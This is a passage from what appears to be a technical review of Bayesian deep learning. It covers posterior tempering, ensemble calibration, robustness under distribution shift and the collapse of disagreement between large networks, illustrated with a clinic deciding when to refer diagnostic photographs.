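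Choosing T from data can also be unstable. *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* simulated a small linear regression 1,000 times at each of three sample sizes, up to 5,000 observations, and tempered only the likelihood. One method trained on 70% of the data and picked the temperature with the lowest error on the other 30%. In the larger samples, it chose a temperature of effectively zero about half the time. In the remaining cases, T grew with the sample size n, roughly as n^0.6. When the model left out a relevant input, Bayesian cross-validation chose temperatures that grew about as fast as n, so extra data hardly narrowed the posterior.

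The paper then drew samples from a survey of the wages of 28,155 American men. Bayesian cross-validation consistently chose a temperature T of effectively zero, while SafeBayes, which never sets T below 1, stayed close to 1. Two analysts with the same wage data could therefore report effectively no uncertainty about the coefficients or the ordinary amount, depending on how they chose T.

The paper's guarantees concern the shape of the posterior after the temperature T is chosen. If T rises more slowly than the number of observations n, the posterior approaches a Gaussian centred on the best-fitting parameter values, with variance proportional to T/n. If T rises more slowly than the square root of n, the posterior mean is also as accurate as the ordinary best-fit estimate in large samples. These results do not establish that the chosen T gives the right spread. The proofs also assume a fixed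 number of parameters, so they cannot be applied to large neural networks.

### Agents that act on their uncertainty

The game-playing agents in *Priors Matter*, which scored higher at lower temperatures, seem to offer a better test because they use their uncertainty to choose actions. They learn by deep Q-learning, in which a network estimates the total future reward of each possible action. The agent draws one network from the posterior, acts on its estimates for several steps, and then draws another. Where the sampled networks disagree, the agent explores by trying different actions. It explores too much if the posterior is too wide, and may never try the best action if the posterior is too narrow.

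Colder agents did better even on Breakout, one of the four games, although the researchers had tuned the other settings on that game at T = 1. The coldest agents, at T = 0, also had an advantage on Deep Sea, a task designed to require exploration.

This does not show that the colder agents had more accurate uncertainty, because the study measured rewards, not calibration. Each agent ran ten sampling chains in parallel, so at T = 0 it became an ensemble of ten MAP estimates, which could still disagree. The Deep Sea result is therefore evidence that disagreement between separately trained networks can be enough for exploration, but not that an agent can explore without any disagreement.

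Further experiments suggest that part of the problem at T = 1 was a poor prior. The researchers fitted a new prior to the weights of networks trained on other tasks. It raised scores at T = 1, almost to the level of T = 0 in three of the four games, but had little effect on scores at T = 0. They also replaced the usual Gaussian likelihood with one fitted to the prediction errors of an already trained agent. With this likelihood, T = 1 beat T = 0 in every game except Asterix, where the agent learned nothing. But all these agents scored well below those with only the improved prior, perhaps because the new likelihood was hard to optimise.

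An exploring agent also differs from a clinic's software because it can try an action in an unfamiliar situation, observe the reward and update its posterior, which may correct its overconfidence. When the software wrongly fails to refer a patient, it often receives no such correction, and the patient is the one harmed. High scores for cold agents are therefore weak support for using cold posteriors to decide when to abstain.

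### Separate constants for noise and disagreement

A single temperature cannot make individual networks more confident while also giving more importance to their disagreements. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, propose a method with one constant for each purpose. It works on the raw class scores of an ensemble that has already been trained, and they note that it could also use networks sampled from a Bayesian posterior. If f_m is the list of scores from network m and f̄ is the average list, the prediction is

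average over m of softmax( [f̄ + c₂(f_m − f̄)] / c₁ )

The constant c₁ acts as an output temperature for every network and mainly adjusts the aleatoric uncertainty. The constant c₂ stretches or shrinks the differences between networks and mainly adjusts the epistemic uncertainty. The designer picks the pair with the lowest negative log-likelihood on labelled calibration data.

Suppose two networks score a familiar photograph 2.1 and 1.9 in favour of disease, and an unfamiliar one 4.5 and 1.5. The average probabilities of disease are 0.88 and 0.90, so the unfamiliar photograph looks slightly safer to diagnose automatically. Setting c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 3 keeps each photograph's mean score but triples the networks' deviations from it. The scores become 2.3 and 1.7 for the familiar photograph and 7.5 and −1.5 for the unfamiliar one. The average probabilities are now 0.88 and 0.59, which makes the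 unfamiliar photograph an obvious case for referral. Output scaling of the average could not reverse the order of the two photographs in this way.

Heiss and colleagues tested the method on six text-classification tasks, each with a full and a reduced training set, using ensembles of language models with 17 million to 770 million parameters. It lowered negative log-likelihood by up to 15% compared with existing calibration methods. On most datasets it also reduced the error rate averaged over all levels of rejection, which ordinary output scaling left unchanged. An ensemble of five networks calibrated this way often beat an ensemble of 50 with output scaling. These gains are useful for abstention because they come from better ranking of the cases as well as better-calibrated confidence.

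However, the calibration and test data in these experiments came from random splits of the same datasets. The evidence on unfamiliar inputs comes from small artificial examples, where the calibrated ensemble became less certain as the inputs moved away from the training data. These examples show that the method can work on such inputs, but not that calibrating on familiar data will reliably give the right c₂.

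A simple case shows how much can depend on its value. Far from the training data, the scores of many networks grow roughly in a straight line. Suppose the scores for disease of two networks are 1.5 and 0.5 times the distance from the training data. Without calibration, both networks become certain of disease as the distance grows, and a larger output temperature only delays this. A large enough c₂ reverses the sign of the lower score, so that the networks end up contradicting each other. With c₁ = 1, the probabilities of disease are:

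| Distance from the training data | c₂ = 1.9 | c₂ = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.997 | 0.50 |

The two values of c₂ are hard to tell apart using calibration photographs at distance 1, but at distance 100 one leads to a confident diagnosis and the other to a referral. Neither result is right in every case. Heiss and colleagues give the example of an electronic component that always fails above 100°C. Even if nobody has tested it above 120°C, it is reasonable to be confident that it will fail at 500°C.

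The method also fails if cooling has reduced the posterior to a single network, because every difference f_m − f̄ is then zero, and no value of c₂ can change that. Stretching the disagreement between networks wouldn't help with the two blood-test patients either, because the mean-field approximation gives both the same spread.

A designer can fit the method without data from the shifted setting, but needs such data to know whether it works there. A clinic that buys a new camera should collect labelled photographs from it and check whether the calibrated program refers the ones it would misjudge. If the check fails, the clinic could refit both constants on some of the new photographs and keep the rest for testing. It would have to repeat the check for each new kind of shift, because a c₂ that suits a new camera may not suit a disease absent from the training data.

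## Whether Bayesian averaging holds up under distribution shift

Recalibrating a program for a new camera requires labelled photographs from that camera, and a clinic may not know that something has changed. Bayesian averaging seems to offer some protection without such photographs, because disagreement between weight settings should lower the network's confidence on unfamiliar inputs.

Researchers have tested Bayesian averaging under two kinds of distribution shift, which is any difference between the training data and the data the network is used on. The first kind uses corrupted images, which are blurry, noisy or otherwise altered but still belong to one of the training classes, so they have a correct label. The second uses foreign images, which belong to none of the training classes, so any confident answer is wrong.

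### The 2019 benchmark

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested networks on data that differed increasingly from their training data. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they applied 16 types of corruption to the test images, each at five intensities. Their methods included a single network with and without output temperature scaling, mean-field variational inference, and a deep ensemble of ten networks. They also tested dropout, which switches off random units during prediction and averages the results, as a substitute for posterior sampling that needs less computation. They did not vary the posterior temperature.

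Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the shift grew, whatever the method. The table gives the expected calibration error for the median altered test set and the level that the worst quarter of them exceeded:

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, worst quarter above | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, worst quarter above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
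| Single network, output scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Variational inference | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Ovadia and colleagues fitted output scaling on unaltered validation images. It helped a good deal under mild corruption but much less under severe corruption, and on a dataset of advertising clicks it made calibration under shift slightly worse. The ensemble did best on most measures, and five networks gave most of the benefit. A single network with twice as many filters did no better than the ordinary one, so the ensemble's advantage did not come from its size alone.

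Variational inference was harder to rank because its results varied by dataset. On handwritten digits, it had the lowest accuracy on the original images but the best scores when they were strongly rotated or displaced. It was difficult to get working on ImageNet and did badly on the advertising data.

Even the ensemble was far from safe. In a test on bacterial DNA, networks trained on ten classes of bacteria had to classify sequences from those classes and 60 others. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the predictions made with at least 90% confidence were correct.

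Later work on more realistic shifts has mostly found the same ranking. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) used datasets whose shifts come from real applications and found that ensembles of Bayesian approximations usually improved both accuracy and calibration over a single approximation. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) covers 420 models trained on eight tasks, including grading retina photographs from different equipment and places. Ensembles were still among the most effective methods, and networks fine-tuned from large pretrained models were better calibrated than networks trained from scratch. Improving calibration under shift often made it worse on familiar data.

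The ranking of methods can also reverse under distribution shift. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) fine-tuned language models on one set of questions. A Laplace approximation added after training had the best calibration on similar questions, but a method that was Bayesian throughout training did better on three of four more distant subjects.

The 2019 results seemed to favour the Bayesian approach, since averaging over several networks beat relying on one. All the Bayesian methods in the benchmark were rough approximations, so it was natural to expect a more exact posterior to do better still.

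### The most exact posterior on corrupted images

Izmailov and colleagues could check this with their Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples at T = 1. They took the networks they had trained on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on the same 16 types of corruption. The accuracies below are averages over all types and intensities:

| Method | Clean images | Corrupted images | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
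| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6% | 70.9% | 18.7 |
| Single network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 12.4 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% | 11.1 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% | 11.5 |
| Simplest stochastic-gradient sampler | 89.3% | 78.8% | 10.5 |
| Stochastic-gradient sampler closest to the reference | 89.6% | 76.4% | 13.2 |

On clean images, the reference method's Bayesian average was six points more accurate than a single network. It lost that entire lead on corrupted images, and at high corruption intensities the single network was more accurate. Under heavy pixelation, which leaves the objects recognisable, the Bayesian average got 44% right and the single network 69%. Its log-likelihood showed the same weakness. Its calibration error was lower than the single network's on some corruptions and higher on others.

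In the last two rows of the table, the sampler whose predictions were closer to the reference was also the less robust of the two. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that a Bayesian method's good performance on corrupted data may be a sign that it approximates the posterior poorly.

They reproduced the problem on MNIST handwritten digits with a small network of two hidden layers, this time varying the temperature. They trained on clean digits and added random noise to the test images. On clean digits, ordinary training and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo at T = 1 and T = 0.001 had similar accuracy. As the noise increased, accuracy fell much faster at T = 1 than with ordinary training, while the cold posterior at T = 0.001 remained about as accurate as ordinary training. Changing the width of the prior at T = 1 did not close the gap.

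The problem starts with the individual networks. At a noise level of 3, an ordinarily trained network still classified nearly 60% of the digits correctly, but a single network drawn from the T = 1 posterior classified only about 20% correctly. Averaging makes up for the weakness of individual samples when the images are clean, but not when they are very noisy.

### The same networks on foreign images

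Losing accuracy on corrupted images would matter less for abstention if the network were also less confident on unfamiliar inputs. Izmailov and colleagues tested this with images from other datasets. They gave their CIFAR-10 networks a mixture of CIFAR-10 images and images from either CIFAR-100, which contains similar-looking photographs, or SVHN, which contains house numbers. They scored each image by the network's confidence in its top class, which should be lower for images from outside CIFAR-10.

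They measured success by the AUC, the area under a curve that plots detections against false alarms. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen foreign image gets lower confidence than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, T = 1 | 0.857 | 0.881 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.853 | 0.853 |
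| ODIN | 0.858 | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.882 | 0.991 |

The Bayesian average beat the deep ensemble on both tests, though by a negligible margin on CIFAR-100. ODIN and the Mahalanobis method are detectors designed only to recognise unfamiliar inputs. The Bayesian average matched ODIN on the harder CIFAR-100 images, but both detectors were far better on house numbers, which look nothing like the training images.

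The posterior that did worst on corrupted images was fairly good at detecting foreign ones, but an AUC of 0.857 means that in about one in seven pairs of a foreign and a familiar image, the foreign image gets the higher confidence. A clinic that mainly wanted to catch photographs of the wrong thing would do better adding a specialised detector than relying on either kind of average. The experiment used only T = 1, so we can't tell from it whether cooling would have weakened detection.

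### Weights that the training data never test

Later the same year, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) offered an explanation for the poor accuracy. In MNIST, the corners of every image are black, so those pixels are always zero. Each unit in the first layer takes a weighted sum of the pixels. The weights on the corner pixels add nothing to this sum, whatever their values, so they don't affect how well the network fits the training labels.

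Suppose a corner pixel is black in every training image. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for a weight attached to that pixel is exactly the prior, so each network drawn from the posterior has a random value for that weight. This is harmless until a test image has a corner pixel that is not black. Under MAP training, weight decay pushes any weight that does not help the fit towards zero, so the pixel has little or no effect even when it is not black.

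Suppose that the clinic's retina photographs have always had a black border, and that a new camera gives 50 of the border pixels a value of 0.5. If the prior variance of each weight is 1, the variance that these pixels add to the sum in a first-layer unit is

50 × 0.5² × 1 = 12.5

which is a standard deviation of about 3.5. At T = 0.01, a cold posterior reduces the variance of each weight to 0.01, and the added variance falls to 0.125. Likelihood tempering at the same temperature leaves it at 12.5, because the likelihood does not depend on these weights and raising it to the power 100 does not change that. The MAP estimate adds nothing. Two designers who both report "T = 0.01" can therefore have networks that react very differently to the new camera.

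The damage depends on the unit's activation function. A common one, the ReLU, outputs zero whenever the unit's sum is negative. Suppose a unit responds to signs of disease, and a photograph gives it a sum of +1 before the border's contribution is added. With the extra variance of 12.5, the sum is negative in about 39% of the sampled networks, which then lose this evidence. With a variance of 0.125, this happens in about 0.2%.

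Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues prove the same result for any fixed linear relation among the inputs, of which black pixels are the simplest case. If two pixels are always equal, for example, the posterior narrows down the sum of their weights but leaves the difference between the weights as wide as under the prior. That difference then affects the output for any test image in which the two pixels are unequal. Convolutional layers, which slide a small filter over the image, have the same weakness if the relation holds in every patch the filter covers.

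One experiment added noise to MNIST images in chosen directions. Noise along the 50 directions in which the training images vary most affected the Bayesian average and the MAP estimate about equally. Along the 50 directions in which they vary least, it badly hurt the Bayesian average but barely affected the MAP estimate.

The theory also predicts that Bayesian averaging will have trouble with very small training sets, which leave many directions untested even for familiar images. With 50 training digits, accuracy was 53.4% for the Bayesian average and 66.4% for the MAP estimate. With 1,000 digits, the two were equally accurate.

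It also explains why rougher methods do better. The MAP estimates in a deep ensemble all have small weights in the untested directions. Mean-field variational inference keeps the full prior spread for a pixel that is always black, but for two pixels that are always equal it makes the untested difference as narrow as the sum, just as it did for the two blood measurements. On a fully connected network for MNIST, the accuracies were:

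| Method | Clean digits | Gaussian noise | Brightness | Stripe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP estimate | 98.5% | 70.6% | 50.6% | 34.1% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 97.9% | 62.5% | 68.9% | 47.7% |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 98.2% | 43.2% | 22.3% | 34.8% |

This result does not always hold. *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) tested regression networks on inputs from regions absent from their training data and found that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's performance depended on the type of unit and network width. With ReLU units, it was more robust overall than mean-field variational inference, but the latter did better in wide networks.

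### How much does cooling help?

Leftover prior spread does not seem to be the whole problem, because cooling the posterior does not reliably fix it. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues tested a cold posterior (T = 0.01) with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Cooling improved accuracy on some types of noise, as the earlier digit experiment had suggested. On MNIST, however, it worsened results for brightened and striped images and gave no significant improvement averaged over all corruptions. Tests at other temperatures and prior widths led to the same conclusion. On CIFAR-10, the overall gain was marginal, and cooling clearly reduced accuracy on clean images.

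The CIFAR-10 comparison does not isolate the effect of temperature, because the cold posterior also had a wider stated prior, with a variance of 1/3 against 1/100 for the ordinary posterior. In the untested directions, cooling to T = 0.01 reduced that variance to about 0.0033, which is a third of the ordinary posterior's 0.01 rather than a hundredth. On MNIST both priors had a variance of 1/100, so the reduction was a hundredfold, but brightness and stripes were still a problem.

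Brightness changes can cause errors partly because adding a constant c to every pixel shifts a convolutional filter's output by c times the sum of the filter's weights. If the shift is negative and large enough, the ReLU sets the whole output to zero. In one MNIST experiment, a Bayesian convolutional network with a heavy-tailed prior did no better than random guessing on brightened and foggy digits, while a deep ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy.

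In the cases studied, cooling is a fairly dependable remedy for random noise but unreliable for other kinds of shift. A clinic could not assume that a temperature that made its program robust to a grainy sensor would also help with a brighter lamp.

### Harmful noise or useful warning

The spread that cooling removes is also the disagreement that was supposed to flag unfamiliar inputs, so these results alone don't justify cold posteriors or giving up on the posterior altogether. In the blood-test example, the spread left over from the prior was correct for the unfamiliar patient, and the methods that removed it were overconfident.

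The two cases differ partly because of the model. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues show that in linear regression with a prior centred on zero, input directions not seen in training widen the predictive distribution without moving its mean. The posterior average is then exactly as accurate as the MAP estimate, and the extra spread serves only as a warning that the input is unfamiliar.

A similar thing happens in a classifier that turns a single weighted sum into a probability. Suppose the familiar part of a photograph gives a score of 3 in favour of disease, which corresponds to a probability of 0.95, and the 50 border pixels add random variance as before:

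| Posterior | Added variance | Average probability of disease | Decision if a referral costs a tenth of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 12.5 | 0.78 | Refer |
| Likelihood tempering, T = 0.01 | 12.5 | 0.78 | Refer |
| Cold posterior, T = 0.01 | 0.125 | 0.95 | Diagnose disease |
| MAP estimate | 0 | 0.95 | Diagnose disease |

For simplicity, the table assumes that the other weights are known exactly. The more probable diagnosis is the same in every row, and at T = 1 the program merely becomes cautious enough to refer the case to a doctor. The referral wastes the doctor's time if the new camera has changed only the border, but it may prevent a mistake if the camera has also changed the colours that the diagnosis depends on.

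In a deep network, the random sums pass through further layers, where they can turn off useful units and change the top class as well as the confidence. This is purely harmful for a system that has to answer every case, but a system that can abstain could tolerate it if confidence fell at least as fast as accuracy.

The evidence on Bayesian averaging under distribution shift is not encouraging. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the small Bayesian networks of Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues had better average log-likelihood and calibration than a MAP estimate, so some of the spread in their predictions was a useful warning of error. Under heavy corruption, the Bayesian networks were much worse than deep ensembles on both measures, and on the strongest pixelation and impulse noise they were worse even than the MAP estimate. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues also argue that a good account of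 uncertainty should not leave a model very unsure about an image that anyone can still recognise.

That objection is fair for pixelated photographs of cats, where we know the corruption is irrelevant to the answer, but the training data don't contain that information. A set of black-bordered photographs can't show whether a grey border matters, so the added variance comes entirely from the prior. In the example, a prior variance of 0.01 at T = 1 would have given the same added variance of 0.125 as cooling did, so neither 12.5 nor 0.125 is evidence about retinas. A designer who cools the posterior to gain robustness is in effect assuming, before seeing any shifted data, that most novelty is harmless. That assumption is probably right for a grainy sensor but wrong for a disease the network has never seen.

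More disagreement between networks does not always reduce accuracy, however. *Parameter Expanded Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (Kim, Nam et al., 2025) rewrote each weight matrix as a product of several matrices, which made a stochastic-gradient sampler explore more widely without any tempering. The sampled networks were more diverse, and the method also did well on shifted images. The effect of disagreement seems to depend on whether the networks differ in how they use the image's features or only in random weights that training never changed.

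### Priors designed for shift

If the size of the warning comes from the prior, designers can try to choose a better prior instead of a lower temperature. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues propose one called EmpCov, for "empirical covariance". It gives the first-layer weights a Gaussian prior with covariance

αΣ + εI

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, α sets the overall scale, I is the identity matrix and ε is a small positive number. The prior is wide in directions in which the training images vary and almost zero in directions in which they do not. For a pixel that is always black, the variance of the weight is just ε. The prior uses the training images but not their labels, so it does not count the labels twice.

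With a convolutional network on MNIST, EmpCov raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 32.7% to 58.3%, and under impulse noise from 90.7% to 96.5%. It helped little with brightness and fog. A second prior, SumFilter, targets those corruptions by favouring filters whose weights add up to nearly zero, so that a uniform change in brightness has little effect. It helped a great deal with both, but not with Gaussian noise. On CIFAR-10, EmpCov was the only Bayesian variant that consistently matched deep ensembles in log-likelihood and calibration, although it still did worse than the MAP estimate on images with altered contrast.

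EmpCov can also do worse than the ordinary Gaussian prior. In one test, ten pixels in each training image revealed the label, but the test images lacked this clue. EmpCov gave those pixels large weights because they varied a lot in the training data. With the fully connected network, its accuracy was 87.0%, compared with 90.8% for the Gaussian prior, and its log-likelihood was much worse.

For abstention, the bigger reservation is that EmpCov works by making the network ignore whatever did not vary in training. This removes noise from the predictions, but also the warning that an input is unfamiliar. Cooling has much the same effect, but it narrows the whole posterior, while EmpCov narrows it only in directions where the training data provide no information. The experiments measured accuracy, log-likelihood and calibration on altered images, so they leave open whether networks with this prior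 can still detect images foreign to the training data.

Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, take the opposite approach and try to strengthen the warning. In an ordinary Bayesian network, the posterior over the weights does not depend on which photograph arrives next. Their prior depends on the new input as well as on the training inputs. With two classes, it multiplies the prior density of each weight setting by p(1 − p) for each of these inputs, where p is the probability of disease that the setting gives for that input.

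A setting that gives the new photograph a probability of 0.5 gets a factor of 0.25, and one that gives it 0.99 gets a factor of 0.0099, about 25 times less. The prior therefore favours settings that give the new photograph a probability near 0.5. If the training labels strongly support a confident answer, they outweigh this single factor. If the photograph lies in a direction that the training data don't constrain, little counteracts the factor and the prediction moves towards 0.5.

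Computing a new posterior for every photograph would take too long, so Slavutsky and Blei train a second network to output an approximate posterior over the last layer's weights for any given input. This network must be trained on shifted data, which is usually unavailable. They simulate it by drawing many small random samples from the training set, some of which will by chance have an unusual mix of cases, and they penalise large differences in performance between samples.

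The method had the highest accuracy in all six image-classification experiments, three with corrupted CIFAR-10 images and three with photographs of faces. In a simulation where the training data lacked the middle values of an input, it also had the lowest calibration error, 0.011 against 0.018 for the next best method, and was correctly less certain for inputs in that gap.

These results are promising but limited. The study used small networks and compared results with three methods that base uncertainty on distance from the training data, but not with deep ensembles or Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. On the real images, it compared accuracy but not the quality of the uncertainty. A tenth of the training images had the corruption that dominated the test set, so the shift changed how common the corruption was rather than introducing a new one.

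The supporting theorem has a similar restriction. It guarantees that one of the random samples will resemble the shifted data if the shifted inputs fall within the range the training data cover. This excludes a shift from black to grey borders in photographs, for example, because resampling black-bordered photographs cannot produce a grey border.

Images from outside the task can supply some of that missing variety. Roschewitz and colleagues added a few unrelated texture images to the data they used to calibrate a trained network. This was the most effective way to improve calibration under shift for single networks, but it worsened the trade-off between familiar and shifted data for ensembles. For ensembles, they recommend calibrating each network on ordinary data before averaging. Neither procedure requires a posterior over the weights or a choice of T.

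## Whether disagreement between models survives in large networks

Most of the evidence on how Bayesian networks treat unfamiliar inputs comes from small networks, because careful sampling takes too long for large ones. Larger networks trained separately often agree more with each other, even on inputs unlike their training data. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, calls this epistemic uncertainty collapse. A clinic that relied on disagreement to flag strange photographs could lose that warning by upgrading to a larger network.

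### A dip where theory predicts a peak

Models should disagree more as the number of weights grows, because a larger network can fit the same data in more ways. More training data should reduce this disagreement, so it should be highest for large networks trained on few examples.

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, tested this by varying the number of hidden units and training images. For each combination, they trained ten networks with two hidden layers and computed the mutual information, the epistemic part of the total entropy. They also tried dropout, with 30 random predictions per input.

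On MNIST digits, disagreement fell with more data, as expected, but it also fell as the networks grew. On CIFAR-10, large networks trained on few images disagreed very little, although theory predicts the most disagreement in that case. Their accuracy was no lower than that of smaller networks trained on the same images, so the problem could not be detected from accuracy.

When large networks had trained on few CIFAR-10 images, the AUC for detecting foreign images of house numbers was below 0.5, so these images tended to cause less disagreement than the familiar ones. A clinic using this score would catch fewer foreign images than if it picked photographs at random. The same happened with small networks trained on many images, which Fellaji and Pennerath could not explain. Detection worked well when the networks were large and trained on many images, as most image classifiers in use are.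 The result is more worrying for a rare disease with only a few hundred labelled photographs.

### Large networks as averages of small ones

Kirsch proposes implicit ensembling as the explanation. A wide layer sums the contributions of many units, and a pooling layer averages over regions of the image, so a large network may behave like an average of many smaller ones. Because an average varies less than its components, large networks would then disagree with each other less than small ones do.

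Suppose small networks give an unfamiliar photograph probabilities of disease that vary with a variance of 0.04, which is a standard deviation of 0.2. If each large network is in effect the average of 16 independent sub-models, the variance between large networks is

0.04 / 16 = 0.0025

and the standard deviation is 0.05. The remaining 0.0375 of variance is now inside each network, where comparing the networks' outputs cannot reveal it. A program that refers photographs when the standard deviation exceeds 0.1 would refer this one with small networks and diagnose it with large ones.

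Sub-models of one network are unlikely to be independent, since they share training data and often features. If the correlation between them were 0.5, the variance would fall only to 0.04 × (0.5 + 0.5/16), or about 0.021.

Kirsch first demonstrated the effect with explicit ensembles. He divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into ensembles of equal size, ranging from 24 single networks to two ensembles of 12. As the ensembles grew, they disagreed less on images of house numbers, and detection of those images slowly got worse. In a toy regression with four data points, disagreement between large ensembles almost vanished even far from the data. Random forests, which average many decision trees, behaved the same way. These results follow from the arithmetic of averaging, so they can't show that a single wide network is itself an ensemble.

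For that question, the more relevant experiment trained ten MNIST networks at each of several widths and used pictures of clothing as the foreign images:

| Width | Accuracy on digits | Disagreement on digits | Disagreement on clothing | AUC for detecting clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 98.0% | 0.040 | 0.228 | 0.824 |
| 8 times | 98.5% | 0.018 | 0.162 | 0.842 |
| 128 times | 98.5% | 0.010 | 0.110 | 0.848 |

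Disagreement on clothing halved, but disagreement on digits fell by about three quarters, so ranking images by disagreement worked slightly better. The collapse in disagreement would mainly harm a system with a fixed threshold, such as 0.15, which is below the average disagreement on clothing at the base width but above it at the largest width. A clinic that refers a fixed share of its photographs would not have this problem.

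Regrouping the 24 networks does not change total uncertainty, because their overall average prediction stays the same. If half the sub-models give a probability of 0.9 and half give 0.1, and every group contains equal numbers of each, then every group predicts 0.5. The total is still 1 bit, but all of it now counts as aleatoric. Band and colleagues' referral score uses total uncertainty, so it would select the same photographs whatever the grouping.

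In the wide MNIST networks, the gap in total entropy between clothing and digits also fell, from 0.482 to 0.275, which regrouping alone could not cause. Averaging raw scores inside a network, before the softmax, might explain the drop, because it tends to give more confident predictions than averaging probabilities.

### Getting the disagreement back

If a large network contains many sub-models, splitting it should recover their disagreement. Kirsch took one MNIST network of 64 times the base width and trained ten masks, each of which kept only some of its units. The training rewarded the masks for differing from each other and for classifying the training digits correctly. The sub-networks disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained networks of the full width, but their total entropy was worse at detecting images of clothing than the original network's entropy. Because the training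 rewarded difference, it may have created some of the sub-networks' disagreement.

Kirsch removed the final pooling layer from large ImageNet classifiers so that each region of an image produced its own prediction. In a ResNet-152, disagreement among 49 regions was a somewhat better guide to accuracy than the original network's entropy, but it was a worse guide in MaxViT, which has a different architecture. The regions of a photograph also show different things, so their disagreement need not reflect uncertainty about the weights. Kirsch considers the results "mixed but promising" and accepts that they do not prove that implicit ensembling causes the collapse.

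He also links the idea to the theory of infinitely wide networks, which he takes to imply that all such networks learn the same function whatever their starting weights. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, analyses a linear model in which this does not happen. When there are more weights than data points, training never changes the part of the starting weights that has no effect on predictions for the training data. Separately trained models therefore keep different random values for that part, and disagree on any input whose prediction depends on it.

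The amount of disagreement then depends on a software setting, the standard deviation of the starting weights. If this is 0.1 and the prior's standard deviation is 1, the ensemble's variance in the untested directions is a hundredth of the exact posterior's, the same as for a cold posterior at T = 0.01. Disagreement between large networks can therefore be too small or too large for reasons unrelated to what the data leave unknown.

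### Weight uncertainty that more data cannot remove

A network's weights can remain uncertain even when its predictions do not. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) studies this in networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. The uncertainty remains because different weight settings compute exactly the same function (non-identifiability) and so cannot be distinguished by any amount of data.

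Swapping two hidden units is the familiar way to change a network's weights without changing its output. A network with more units than it needs can also split one unit's contribution between two. Suppose a unit has an input weight of 2 and an output weight of 2, so for a positive input x it contributes 2 × 2x = 4x. Two units, one with both weights equal to 1 and the other with both equal to √3 (about 1.73), contribute x and 3x, which also add up to 4x. The squared weights add up to 8 in both cases, so a Gaussian prior gives both arrangements the same density.

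Any other split works too. Rügamer derives the distribution of the shares, and for two units with a single input, every split is equally likely, however large the dataset. Experiments with up to 16,384 data points agreed with the theory. When the network had exactly as many units as it needed, the variance of its predictions shrank towards zero as the dataset grew, while the variance of its weights stayed constant.

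Rügamer concludes that predictive variance gives an incomplete picture of epistemic uncertainty. This is true if the weights matter, such as when compressing a network or checking whether a sampler has converged. The limitation matters little for abstention, which depends only on the predictions. Rügamer also notes that working with functions instead of weights largely avoids the problem.

Unlike weights that never affect predictions, the weights attached to always-black border pixels change predictions when a new camera makes the border grey. Rügamer's theory excludes that case by assuming that inputs can vary in every direction. A large spread in the weights is therefore not evidence that models will disagree about unfamiliar photographs.

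### Cooling a large network

Cooling reduces disagreement further. Marek and colleagues explain that it removes the spread within each peak of the posterior but not the differences between peaks, so how much disagreement is lost depends on how many peaks the samples cover.

Suppose that, of the variance of 0.04 between small networks, 0.03 comes from differences between peaks and 0.01 from the spread within them. If the peaks are equally high and the spread within each is proportional to T, the variances are:

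| Posterior samples | Small networks | Averages of 16 sub-models |
|---|---|---|
| Several peaks, T = 1 | 0.04 | 0.0025 |
| Several peaks, T = 0.01 | 0.0301 | 0.0019 |
| One peak, T = 1 | 0.01 | 0.0006 |
| One peak, T = 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.000006 |
| One MAP estimate | 0 | 0 |

Cooling reduces disagreement only a little if the samples cover several peaks, but nearly eliminates it if they cover only one, as with a Laplace approximation. Several peaks help only if their networks compute different functions, and many peaks are copies of one another with the units swapped. Wenzel and colleagues found that larger networks performed best at lower temperatures, so a designer who tunes T for accuracy may cool a large network most. Neither Kirsch nor Fellaji and Pennerath varied the posterior temperature, so the combined effect of size and cooling is an inference.

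Very wide mean-field networks can have the opposite problem, returning to the prior and disagreeing even on familiar inputs. *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments of Variational Bayesian Linear Neural Networks* (2026) shows that, in linear networks, tempering the likelihood can only partly fix this because the mean and variance need different temperatures. The temperature must shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the width to recover the correct mean, but in proportion to one over the width to recover the correct variance. If the network is made 100 times wider, the temperature must be divided by 10 for the mean and by 100 for the variance.

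### When agreement is justified

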